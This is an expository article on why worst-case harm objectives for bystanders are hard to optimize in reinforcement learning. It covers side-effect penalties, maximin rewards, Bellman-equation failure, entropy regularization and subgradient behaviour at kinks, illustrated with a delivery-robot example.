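# Why worst-case harm objectives are hard to train in reinforcement learning

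## What does it mean to train an agent on its harm to the worst-off bystander?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent often shares its environment with bystanders, people or other programs that it can harm but that are not being trained. A designer can discourage this harm by lowering the agent's reward when it occurs. With several bystanders, the designer has to combine their harms into one number, usually by adding them up. A worst-case harm objective instead counts only the harm to the bystander who suffers most. This objective is simple to write down but much harder to train on than a sum.

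### Rewards, policies and gradients

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return if it starts in state s and follows its policy.

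Q-learning is one of two methods relevant here for finding a policy with a high expected return. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The tabular form stores one number for each state-action pair, so it works only when there are few enough pairs to list.

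Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with parameters, often a neural network, and training shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return J. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, states the theorem that supplies this direction:

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and E is an average over the states and actions that the policy itself produces. REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of this kind, replaces Q with the return from an episode the agent has played. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the update makes actions that led to high returns more likely and actions that led to low returns less likely. The agent therefore learns which behaviour is good or bad only from a single number, the return, so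 any concern for bystanders has to be included in that number.

### From a side-effect penalty to the worst-off bystander

A reward written for one task usually leaves out most of what can go wrong along the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that has to cross a room quickly when a vase stands on the shortest path. Nothing in the task reward favours walking around the vase. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that at each step the agent receives

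r − β · d

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline (for instance, the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing), and β sets how much the departure costs. With a suitable β the penalty outweighs the few steps the agent would save by breaking the vase. It does not outweigh the large reward for making an omelette, a task that requires broken eggs.

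The deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose is based on which states the agent could still reach. But a change that preserves the agent's own options can still harm someone with different abilities or aims. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead makes the reward depend on other agents' returns. The trained agent first acts alone until its task ends in a terminal state. The other agents then start from whatever state it left behind and follow fixed policies they acquired beforehand. When the trained agent finishes, it receives an extra reward that reflects how well the others can expect to do.

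In the sum version, the reward for the step into a terminal state s′ is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · Σ_i α_i · V_i(s′)

where r₁ is the trained agent's own task reward and V_i(s′) is the expected return of agent i from s′, averaged over the value functions that agent i might have. The α's are what the paper calls caring coefficients, and they set how much each agent counts. The worst-off version, r_min, replaces the sum with a minimum:

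α₁ · r₁ + γ · min_i α_i · V_i(s′)

On every earlier step, both versions give the agent only α₁ · r₁. Alamdari and colleagues took the idea of focusing on the worst-off bystander from the maximin or "Rawlsian" welfare function, which rates a society by the welfare of its worst-off member.

Replacing the sum with a minimum changes what the coefficients do. In the sum, a larger α_i always gives agent i's return more weight. In r_min, it also affects which agent counts as worst-off. Where returns are negative, as in a task with a reward of −1 per step, a larger α_i lowers agent i's weighted return and makes that agent more likely to be the minimum. Where returns are positive, a larger α_i raises the weighted return, so agent i may no longer be the minimum, and a designer who raised the coefficient to protect that agent could end up with a reward that ignores them.

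*Be Considerate* contains another worst-case reward, r_worst, which is easy to confuse with r_min. It takes the minimum over all value functions with non-zero probability, rather than over agents. Suppose one bystander will have a return of −2 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while another will have −5 for certain. With all coefficients equal to 1, r_worst uses −20, the lowest possible return. r_min first averages the uncertain bystander's returns to −3.8, so the other bystander is the worst-off and the minimum is −5. Alamdari and colleagues suggest r_worst for avoiding rare disasters, and give fairness between individuals as the motive for r_min.

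When a reward arrives only at the end of a task, an agent may try to avoid it by never finishing if the others' returns are negative. For the reward that averages over value functions, Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent cannot gain by stalling if there is no discounting, every step of the task has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. Under these conditions, the agent's total reward falls without limit if it never finishes, while finishing gives a finite total. The same argument applies to r_min, because the minimum of finitely many finite returns is finite.

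### What the gridworld experiments tested

Alamdari and colleagues ran their experiments with tabular Q-learning in gridworlds, small maps on which agents move from square to square. The environments were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result.

The main quantitative test used a map called Craft-World, where two agents each have to build a box and both need the only key to the factory. With a caring coefficient of 0, the trained agent left with the key, and the next agent could not do its task. With a positive coefficient, it put the key back before leaving. As the coefficient grew, it also carried wood and tools to the factory for the next agent, eventually losing more than the next agent gained. In a variant where both agents were present at once, returning the key lowered the trained agent's return from −24 to −25 and raised the other agent's from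 −123 to −33. These runs show that the agent responds to the coefficient, but they can't distinguish a sum over bystanders from a minimum, since with one bystander the two are the same.

On a second map, the trained agent had more than one other agent to consider. The shortest path to the exit crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever someone walked through it. The objective was the sum version, with a separate coefficient for each agent. When the owner's coefficient was 0, the trained agent cut through the garden, and at 1 it went around. At 10 it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced a third agent onto the longer path.

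The doll example comes closest to training an agent on its harm to the worst-off bystander. Six agents enter a room one at a time, each from its own entry point, to play with a doll, and every step carries a penalty of 1. The trained agent chooses where to leave the doll for whoever comes next. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022, conference version) reports that the best policy leaves the doll close to the majority of the agents when the objective uses the average over value functions, and where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest when it uses the worst case. A further variant, which penalizes only losses relative to the starting state, leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

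This example uses r_worst as its worst-case reward, not r_min. The two nearly coincide here because each of the six value functions belongs to a different agent, and r_min with equal coefficients would rank the doll's possible resting places in the same order. But none of the reported results uses r_min. Alamdari and colleagues say they saw the same trend under their other formulations when they varied the coefficients, but they give no figures. They dropped the formula from the 2022 version and kept the idea in words, as they did in a follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024). There they also mention a milder alternative, the generalized Gini welfare function, which gives larger coefficients to agents with lower returns while still counting everyone else.

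The doll example shows that an agent can learn a sensible policy from a worst-case reward, at least on a small map, but the conditions were very favourable. The other agents had already been trained, so their value functions were available before the trained agent took its first step. The minimum was therefore a known number at every terminal state, and Q-learning could treat it like any other reward. Training for the whole example took about 23 seconds. An agent with a neural-network policy that learns about harm from its own experience has to differentiate the minimum and work out from a handful of noisy episodes which bystander is worst-off, neither of which was necessary here.

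### Harms, and a maximum written as weights

The training problem is easier to follow in terms of harm than in terms of return. Let h_i, the harm to bystander i, be the negative of that bystander's return. Returns of −2 and −5 become harms of 2 and 5, and the smallest return becomes the largest harm:

min_i (−h_i) = −max_i h_i

Maximizing the smallest return is thus the same problem as minimizing the largest harm, which is why papers also call the objective min-based or max-min. The worst-case harm term is max_i h_i, and a bystander whose harm equals it is an active bystander. Harms here are averages over many episodes, whereas r_min is a minimum taken at the end of each episode.

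A maximum can also take the form of a choice of weights. Give each bystander a weight w_i, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1. Then

max_i h_i = max over w of Σ_i w_i · h_i

A weighted average can never exceed the largest of the numbers in it, so the right-hand side is at most max_i h_i. It reaches that value when all the weight is on a bystander with the largest harm. For harms of 2 and 5, equal weights give 3.5, while weights of 0 and 1 give 5. The second set of weights is called one-hot because it puts everything on one bystander. If two bystanders tie for the largest harm, any split of the weight between them gives the same maximum. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same technique for returns, where the worst case is a minimum over the weights.

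The rewriting is useful because reinforcement learning can already handle a weighted sum with fixed weights. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that one can use those weights to combine the separate rewards into a single reward and run a standard algorithm on it. They also explain why a designer cannot simply choose sensible weights in advance. Fixed weights give no direct control over any individual return, so one of them can end up very small even though the weights looked reasonable. Which weights would prevent this depends on the combinations of returns that the agent can achieve, and the designer does not know those beforehand. In a worst-case objective, the weights are therefore the solution to a maximization, and that solution changes as the policy changes.

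### A delivery robot and two bystanders

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has one robot, two bystanders and one adjustable number. The robot sends a share θ of its deliveries past bystander A and the rest past bystander B. A delivery past A does 3 units of harm to A, and a delivery past B does 1 unit of harm to B. Both routes earn the same task reward, so only the harms matter. Per delivery, on average,

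h_A = 3θ and h_B = 1 − θ

| Share past A (θ) | Harm to A | Harm to B | Total harm | Worst-case harm | Active bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | A and B |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | A |

The total harm is 1 + 2θ, which is smallest at θ = 0. An agent that minimizes the total sends every delivery past B, because moving a delivery to A's side adds 3 units of harm to A and removes only 1 from B.

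The worst-case harm term, by contrast, falls and then rises as θ increases. While θ is small, B is the active bystander, and the term falls as the robot moves deliveries away from B. Once A's harm exceeds B's, A is active, and the term rises three times as steeply as it fell. The term turns where the harms are equal. Solving 3θ = 1 − θ gives θ = 0.25 and a harm of 0.75 to each bystander. Park and colleagues draw the same pattern for two returns, with the max-min solution on the line where the returns are equal.

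Compared with θ = 0, this solution increases total harm by half a unit and reduces the worst-case harm by a quarter of a unit. A designer might accept that tradeoff because an objective that only sums harm allows any amount of harm to one bystander, as long as the harm to the others falls by slightly more. The worst-case term rules this out, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance which bystander would be harmed.

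The weights also have a solution in this example, which is 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B. With weight w_A on A and 1 − w_A on B, the weighted harm changes by 4w_A − 1 for each unit of θ, so the robot's best response is θ = 0 if w_A is above 0.25 and θ = 1 if it is below. When w_A is exactly 0.25, the weighted harm is 0.75 whatever the robot does, so every θ is equally good. No fixed pair of weights therefore has θ = 0.25 as its only minimum, and to hold the robot there, the weights have to change in response to what it does.

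## Which worst case is being optimized, and why does ordinary reinforcement learning not solve it?

The worst-case harm term, max_i h_i, is the largest of the bystanders' average harms. A designer could instead take the largest harm at the end of each episode, or at each step, and then average. The best policy for one of these objectives can be a poor policy for another, and standard algorithms have the most trouble with max_i h_i.

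### Three places to take the maximum

Let c_i be the harm to bystander i at one step and H_i the total over an episode, so that h_i is the average of H_i over episodes. With E for that average, the three objectives are:

- the worst harm at each step, E[ Σ_t max_i c_i ]
- the worst harm in each episode, E[ max_i H_i ]
- the largest expected harm, max_i E[ H_i ], which is the worst-case harm term

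Each is at least as large as the one below it. Within an episode, the step-by-step maxima add up to at least the total harm of any one bystander. In every episode the worst harm is at least bystander j's harm, so the expected worst harm is at least h_j. This holds for every j, so the expected worst harm is at least the largest expected harm. This is a case of Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function, such as the maximum, is at least the function of the average. The expected worst harm equals the largest expected harm when the same bystander is worst off in every episode.

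Suppose that each episode of the delivery robot is one delivery. With probability θ the robot passes A and the worst harm is 3; otherwise it passes B and the worst harm is 1. The expected worst harm is

3θ + (1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ

which is smallest at θ = 0. The largest expected harm, by contrast, is smallest at θ = 0.25. The expected worst harm here is the same as the total harm. Whenever a step harms at most one bystander, the largest harm at that step equals the sum of the harms, so a designer who takes the maximum at every step ends up training on the sum that the worst-case objective was meant to replace.

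Longer episodes separate all three. If an episode is a day of four deliveries, the harms per delivery are:

| Policy | Worst harm at each step | Worst harm in each day | Largest expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four past B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each past A with probability 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.75 |
| One past A, then three past B | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The random policy minimizes the largest expected harm, but it does worse than avoiding A altogether when judged by each day's worst harm, because it passes A two or more times on about a quarter of days. The fixed rotation does well on both measures, but it does worse than sending everything past B on the step-by-step measure.

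### What existing methods optimize

Several methods take the minimum over returns before they finish averaging. The reward r_min from Alamdari and colleagues takes this minimum separately for each terminal state. If chance decides which terminal state the trained agent reaches, r_min targets an expected worst harm. With one delivery per episode, the robot trained on r_min would go past B every time. In a deterministic gridworld, a deterministic policy always ends in the same state from a given start, so it doesn't matter whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over terminal states.

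*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) introduced GGF-DQN, which adapts deep Q-learning to the generalized Gini welfare function. This function becomes the minimum as the weight on the lowest return approaches 1. The network estimates a separate return for each user, and each update picks the next action whose vector of returns has the highest welfare. The intended objective was the welfare of the expected returns, but the update computes welfare after each sampled transition, before averaging over the possible next states. Siddique and colleagues point out that GGF-DQN therefore optimizes an expected welfare, which is a lower bound on the intended objective by Jensen's inequality. For harms, the corresponding quantity is an upper bound on the largest expected harm.

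Some researchers prefer the per-episode version. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) describe a policy that tosses a coin to decide which of two users gets a return of 1 and which gets nothing. Each user's expected return is 0.5, but one of them gets nothing in every episode. Fan and colleagues prefer a policy that reliably gives both users slightly less than 0.5. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment.

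Which view is right depends on who the bystanders are. If the same two neighbours live beside the robot's routes all year, the harms of different days add up, and what matters to them is the average. If each episode affects different people, or a single episode can do irreversible harm, fair odds are little comfort to the victim. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work to give a similar rule, that the welfare of expected returns suits a policy that runs repeatedly and expected welfare suits one that runs once. In the paper's Fair-Taxi environment, a taxi serves two groups of passengers, and the welfare function is logarithmic. The policy optimized for expected welfare served both groups in every episode, while the policy optimized for the welfare of expected returns served only one group per episode, chosen at random.

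### Why the largest expected harm has no ordinary Bellman equation

Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation works because a return is a sum. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) explains that a nonlinear function of returns loses this additive structure, so the Bellman equation no longer applies. When the objective is the largest expected harm rather than a sum, the best way to continue from a state depends on what the agent did earlier or would do in some other state.

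Suppose that a coin toss each morning sends the robot to a northern or a southern depot. Both routes are open from the northern depot, but only one is open from the southern. If the open southern route runs past A, the robot should send every northern delivery past B, because A already suffers enough on southern days. If it runs past B, the robot should send half of its northern deliveries past A, which gives both bystanders an expected harm of 0.75. If the northern depot were the only one, the robot should send a quarter of its deliveries past A. The right behaviour in the north therefore depends on which southern route is open, and a value computed only from what follows the northern depot can't take that into account.

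Kim and colleagues describe the same problem more generally, saying that the contribution of any action depends on the policy's whole vector of expected returns. Siddique and colleagues describe the result as dynamic inconsistency. A policy that is optimal from the start of an episode can look wrong from a later state, so the agent has an incentive to switch, and dynamic programming can't find the policy directly. Policy-gradient methods avoid this obstacle because they can estimate each bystander's harm separately and then combine the gradients. The policy-gradient versions of the Gini algorithm optimize the intended objective instead of the bound.

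The ordinary Bellman equation also fails when the objective is the worst harm in each episode, but in this case because it lacks information about the past. Once the robot has made one delivery past A, it should make the rest of the day's deliveries past B, so the state has to include the harm done so far. *Nonlinear Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Provable Guarantees* (Peng and Fain, 2023) uses a "reward-aware" version of value iteration, the standard method of solving the Bellman equation by repeated updates. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, by Peng, Fain and Tian, extends the equation itself to include the time and the reward accumulated so far.

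With this larger state, Kim and colleagues turn the objective back into an ordinary sum. At each step the agent receives the change in the quantity the designer cares about, and a standard algorithm can learn from these changes. For the worst harm, the change is the rise in the running maximum. In the fixed rotation, the first delivery raises the maximum from 0 to 3 and the next three don't raise it, so the total is 3, which is the worst harm of the day.

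The drawback of the larger state is that it contains a running total for every bystander, and these totals can take a continuous range of values even in a small environment. Per-episode objectives can also be hard to compute exactly. Fan and colleagues prove that unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns, even in a deterministic environment. Minimizing the worst harm can be hard too. If a robot has a list of tasks and must decide which of two bystanders each task will harm, minimizing the worst total means splitting the harm as evenly as possible, which is the NP-hard partition problem. The largest expected harm is easier to minimize in this respect, because an agent can split a task between bystanders by choosing at random.

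### The need for a random policy

An ordinary reinforcement learning problem with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic optimal policy, and Q-learning searches for such a policy. If the robot in the example keeps no record of earlier deliveries, its only deterministic policies are always passing A and always passing B. Their worst-case harms are 3 and 1, while the best mixture of the two has a worst-case harm of 0.75. An algorithm that considers only deterministic policies therefore can't find the best mixture, however long it trains.

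Memory can replace randomness, as in the fixed rotation. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) found in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that agents that track their accumulated rewards reach fairer outcomes than agents that respond only to the current state. But minimizing the largest expected harm doesn't require memory. The 2020 paper on the Gini function proves that for an objective of this kind, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal if policies can be random.

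### Solving for visits, then for weights

Park and colleagues start from a description of the problem in which the objective becomes simple. Let d(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to be in state s and take action a. A bystander's expected harm is then a weighted sum of these visits, so it's linear in d even though it may be a complicated function of the policy's parameters. In terms of harm, their linear program is

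minimize z, subject to Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) · c_i(s, a) ≤ z for every bystander i

together with two conditions on the visits. No visit count can be negative, and the visits to each state have to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The policy follows from the solution by division: in state s, the agent takes action a with probability d(s, a) / Σ_a′ d(s, a′).

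For one delivery, the program has two visit counts, d_A and d_B, which add up to 1. Minimizing z subject to 3d_A ≤ z and d_B ≤ z gives d_A = 0.25 and z = 0.75. But to write the program, the designer needs to know the harm of every action and the probability of every transition, and a learning agent usually knows neither.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the unknowns of the dual are the weights on the bystanders and a value for each state, and it amounts to

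max over w of [ min over policies of Σ_i w_i · h_i ]

For fixed weights, the part in brackets has an ordinary Bellman equation, so only the search over the weights remains. In the robot example, if A has weight w_A, the best response has a weighted harm equal to the smaller of 3w_A and 1 − w_A. This rises to 0.75 at w_A = 0.25 and then falls. Park and colleagues prove the general result for returns. In terms of harms, the lowest achievable weighted harm is a piecewise linear, concave function of the weights, so any local maximum the search finds is also a global maximum.

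The dual gives the correct worst-case harm, but not necessarily the policy that achieves it. At the robot's best weights, 1/4 and 3/4, both routes have a weighted harm of 0.75, so an agent that picks the action with the lowest weighted harm has no reason to prefer either one. It can't infer from these two equal values that it should choose B three times as often as A.

Park and colleagues illustrate this indeterminacy with an example that has one state and three actions, whose returns on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The best weights are equal, and under them the first two actions tie at 1.5. A greedy agent always takes the same one of these two, so one objective gets 0, although the third action would have given both objectives 1. The right policy chooses between the first two at random with equal probability, which gives both objectives an average of 1.5.

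### What entropy regularization changes

To break the tie, Park and colleagues reward randomness by adding τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions, to each return. The best policy for fixed weights is then unique. In a one-state problem, it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−h/τ), where h is the action's weighted harm.

The bonus would not be enough if the weights stayed the same. At 1/4 and 3/4, both routes would still cost 0.75, and the robot would choose them equally often, for a worst-case harm of 1.5. But the bonus also moves the best weights. In the robot example the weight on A becomes

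w_A = (1 + τ ln 3) / 4

which is about 0.277 when τ is 0.1. A delivery past A now costs 0.832 and one past B costs 0.723. This gap makes the robot choose B exactly three times as often as A, which restores θ = 0.25. The result is the same for any τ up to about 2.7, after which the robot drifts toward an even split.

In other problems, the bonus changes the policy as well. In the three-action example, setting τ to 1 makes the agent take the third action about 23% of the time, which lowers the average for each objective from 1.5 to 1.38 per step. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) states that the loss in value is proportional to τ.

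A very small τ reduces this loss but makes the policy highly sensitive to the weights. With τ = 0.001, the robot's best weight on A is only 0.0003 above 1/4. If the learned weight is 0.001 too low, the robot sends about 95% of its deliveries past A, and if it is 0.001 too high, the robot sends more than 99% past B. Regularization therefore identifies the right mixture, but an agent with noisy weight estimates still needs a τ large enough to stay close to that mixture. The smoothing applies only to the choice of action, and the maximum over bystanders remains a hard maximum.

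### An algorithm that does not need a model

The algorithm that Park and colleagues built on this theory alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. It first updates a Q-network for the current weights, using a form of Q-learning that includes the entropy bonus. It then copies the network several times, gives each copy slightly different weights, and trains them all for one step on the same stored experience. A linear regression across the copies estimates how the objective changes with the weights. The algorithm uses this estimate to update the weights, keeping them non-negative and summing to 1. In a traffic-light task, about 20 copies were enough for a good estimate, but the copies take memory and computing time. Byeon and colleagues later set out to reduce both.

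In that task, the agent controlled an intersection with heavier traffic from the north and south, and each direction's return reflected its waiting times. The new algorithm learned weights of 0.43 for north and 0.30 for south, against 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. Its lowest return across the four directions was −1,455, compared with −2,397 for ordinary deep Q-learning on the average reward. The per-episode surrogate, a version of GGF-DQN that uses the minimum, reached −1,837, which was better than optimizing the average but still 382 below the new algorithm.

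### When the easier surrogates are good enough

The expected worst harm is an upper bound on the largest expected harm, so a policy that keeps it low keeps both low. Where the two objectives disagree, though, the agent may miss a better policy. In the robot example with one delivery per episode, optimizing the expected worst harm leads to a worst-case harm of 1 instead of 0.75. Whether this matters depends on how much the designer would gain by spreading harm across episodes.

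The gap is small when the same bystander is almost always worst off, or when an episode is long enough for chance to average out. If the robot passes A with probability 0.25, the expected worst harm per delivery falls from 1.07 with four deliveries a day to about 0.82 with 100 and 0.77 with 1,000. These figures take the maximum at the end of the day. Taking it at every step gives 1.5 however long the day lasts, so the per-step maximum is a good substitute only if the same bystander suffers most at nearly every step.

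Experiments with GGF-DQN only partly fit this account. Siddique and colleagues found that it did well in a simple task with two endangered species, while algorithms that learn random policies did better at controlling traffic lights. They suggest that the traffic task may need random policies, partly because the agent can't observe everything relevant.

A surrogate can also be hard to learn from even when its best policy is the right one. In Four-Room, a maze where Park and colleagues placed one item of one type and three of another, a skilled agent can collect everything in every episode, so both objectives have the same solution. The new algorithm almost found it, with average returns of 0.96 and 2.88 for the two types. The minimum-based version of GGF-DQN reached only 0.64 and 0.60, both lower than with Q-learning on the average reward. Park and colleagues explain that the minimum stays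 at zero until the agent collects both types of item, which rarely happens early in training, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from at first.

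## What does the gradient of a worst-case objective contain?

After estimating the gradient of each bystander's harm, a policy-gradient agent combines these gradients into one update. It adds them if the objective uses the sum of harms, but for a worst-case harm term it almost always uses the gradient of one bystander's harm and discards the rest.

### One gradient or a mixture

The gradient ∇h_i lists how fast the harm to bystander i changes with each policy parameter. It has the same form as the policy gradient for returns, except that the expected harm to bystander i after each action replaces the expected return.

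Suppose bystander j is strictly worst off under the current policy. Harms change continuously with the policy's parameters, so j is still worst off after any small enough change to them. The worst-case harm term equals h_j for these nearby policies, so its gradient is ∇h_j.

When several bystanders tie, the answer depends on which way the policy moves. A short move in direction v changes each active bystander's harm at the rate ∇h_i · v, and the harm that rises fastest, or falls slowest, immediately becomes the largest. The worst-case harm term changes at the rate

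max over active i of ∇h_i · v

This is a case of Danskin's theorem, which J. M. Danskin published in 1967. The theorem also covers the weighted form of the objective, max over w of Σ_i w_i · h_i. The maximizing weights change with the policy, but the gradient needs no extra term for this, so the agent can hold them fixed and differentiate the weighted sum. These weights are one-hot unless two or more h_i tie for the maximum.

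At a tie, any split of the weight among the active bystanders is equally good, so the candidate gradients are all the weighted averages of those bystanders' gradients. Each candidate is a subgradient. Boyd gives this rule for convex functions in Stanford lecture slides. Harms are generally not convex in a neural network's parameters, but a broader definition, the Clarke subdifferential, gives the same candidates. It consists of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients at nearby points.

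For the delivery robot, the gradient is −1 when θ is below 0.25, where B is active, and 3 when θ is above 0.25, where A is active. At θ = 0.25, putting weight w_A on A and the rest on B gives a subgradient of 4w_A − 1, which can take any value from −1 to 3. Since this range includes zero and the problem is convex, θ = 0.25 is a minimum. The subgradient is zero when w_A = 0.25, the same weight that solved the maximization over weights.

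*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) studies a related objective. At each step, the environment may, with a small probability, send the agent to any state. The agent minimizes its expected cost in the worst case, in which these jumps always lead to the costliest state. The gradient is a weighted sum of two ordinary policy gradients, one for episodes from the usual starting states and one for episodes from the costliest state, so the second term depends on a single maximizer. Wang and Zou prove that this formula gives the true gradient almost everywhere and a subgradient at the remaining points.

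### Why the kinks matter

The kinks matter even though a policy with random initial parameters has no chance of producing an exact tie, and the gradient exists everywhere else. *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (Burke, Curtis and colleagues, 2018) confirms that this holds for a very broad class of functions, but adds that in most interesting cases the function has a kink at its minimum.

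Lowering the largest harm tends to equalize harms, so training tends to move toward a kink in the objective, where two or more bystanders tie for the largest harm. If only one bystander has the largest harm and some small change to the policy would reduce it, the agent can keep improving until another bystander's harm is equally large. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that, under mild conditions, the minimum of a weighted maximum makes all the weighted terms equal. A solution can lie away from a kink if no policy can reduce the worst-off bystander's harm any further.

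The gradient also doesn't show when a tie is near. On a smooth function such as θ², the slope shrinks to zero as θ approaches the minimum, so a fixed step size produces smaller and smaller moves. In the robot example, the slope is 3 at θ = 0.9 and still 3 at θ = 0.26. *Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search* (Asl and Overton, 2017) points out that on functions with kinks, the size of the gradient doesn't indicate how far away a minimum is. He (2021) concludes in lecture slides that the step size itself has to decrease during training.

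### Steps that raise the worst-case harm

An update multiplies the gradient by a step size α and subtracts the result from the parameters. At θ = 0.26, the worst-case harm is 0.78. With α = 0.01, the robot moves to θ = 0.23, which lowers the worst-case harm to 0.77. With α = 0.02, it moves to θ = 0.20, which raises the worst-case harm to 0.80. Any step size above about 0.013 increases the worst-case harm from this starting point, and at θ = 0.251 the limit is a tenth of that. Davenport (2020) points out in course notes that an algorithm with preset step sizes can even leave the exact solution, because the subgradient it picks there need not be zero.

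From θ = 0.26 or 0.251, a short enough step would still have helped. At the exact solution, following either bystander's gradient raises the worst-case harm however short the step, but there the robot has nothing left to gain. With more than one parameter, the same can happen at a kink where a better policy is available. Suppose that the robot can also drive more cautiously at no cost to its task, and that each unit of caution c lowers both harms by one unit:

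h_A = 3θ − c and h_B = 1 − θ − c

At θ = 0.25 and c = 0, both harms are 0.75. The gradient of A's harm is (3, −1), with the slope for θ first, so a descent step lowers θ by 3α and raises c by α. A's harm falls by 10α, but B's rises by 2α and is now the larger of the two. A descent step on B's harm, whose gradient is (−1, −1), raises A's harm by 2α. Following either bystander's gradient alone therefore increases the worst-case harm, even though raising c alone would lower both harms.

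*Subgradient Methods* (Boyd and Mutapcic, 2008) therefore recommends recording the best point so far, since the latest one may be worse. In reinforcement learning, this requires running many additional episodes with each past policy to find out which had the lowest worst-case harm.

### Steepest descent that stops at the wrong point

A natural precaution is a line search, which tries several step sizes along the gradient and accepts only one that lowers the objective. Philip Wolfe showed in 1975 that this can fail even when every search finds the best possible step. His function has two variables:

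f(x, y) = 5√(9x² + 16y²) if x ≥ |y|, and 9x + 16|y| otherwise

The function is convex. It is also a worst-case objective, because at every point it equals the maximum of an infinite family of linear functions. Its kinks lie on the line y = 0 where x ≤ 0.

The algorithm starts at (16, 9), where f is 300. The direction of steepest descent is diagonal, and f is lowest along it at (4.48, −2.52), which is the starting point scaled by 0.28 and reflected across the x-axis. Every step scales and reflects the point in the same way, so f falls from 300 to 84, then to about 23.5, and on toward zero as the points approach (0, 0). The algorithm lowers f at every step and reaches a kink only in the limit, yet it converges to a point that is not even a local minimum, because f keeps falling as x becomes negative.

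*A Quasi-Newton Approach to Nonsmooth Convex Optimization Problems in Machine Learning* (2008) reports the same failure when starting from (2, 1), and avoids it with an algorithm that also estimates the function's curvature. The failure can also occur when the function has a minimum instead of falling forever. *A nonsmooth nonconvex descent algorithm* (2019) uses a version with an added term that gives it a unique minimum of −8 at (−1, 0), and steepest descent still often ends at (0, 0).

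Exact line searches take too much computation for problems with many parameters, so Asl and Overton studied line searches that need less. They used the function a|x| + y, a V-shaped valley whose floor slopes down forever. The cautious robot's worst-case harm has a similar shape, with a V in θ and a steady slope in c. The line search accepts a step only if it decreases the function by at least a fraction q of the amount expected from the slope, and the step isn't too short. On this function, the second condition forces every step to cross the valley floor. If a is at least 1 and exceeds √(1/q − 1), which is 3 when q = 0.1, the steps shrink so quickly that their total length is finite, and the algorithm converges to a point on the floor even though the function has no lower limit.

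Reinforcement learning algorithms usually use preset step sizes instead of line searches, so these results don't imply that training will stop at the wrong place. With suitably decreasing steps, subgradient methods converge on convex problems. But the cause of the failure still applies in reinforcement learning. Most of each step goes into crossing the kink, and little goes in the direction that would lower every active harm together.

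### What the gradient leaves out

With ten bystanders and no tie, nine of the ten gradients have no effect on the update. To first order, a step of size α along the active bystander's gradient changes the harm to another bystander i by

−α · ∇h_i · ∇h_j

where j is the active bystander. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, bystander i benefits by accident. If they conflict, i's harm rises. From θ = 0.5, a step with α = 0.05 takes the robot to 0.35. A's harm falls from 1.5 to 1.05 and B's rises from 0.5 to 0.65, but the objective registers only the improvement of 0.45. The increase in B's harm would begin to count only when it reached A's.

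Some harm to B is unavoidable here, because every delivery has to pass someone. But the update can harm B even when the agent could have helped A without doing so. Following the gradient of A's harm changes each parameter in proportion to how much that helps A, regardless of the effect on anyone else. In the cautious robot example, when A is worst off, the update moves θ three times as far as c, because θ has three times the effect on A. Moving θ harms B, while raising c would have helped both.

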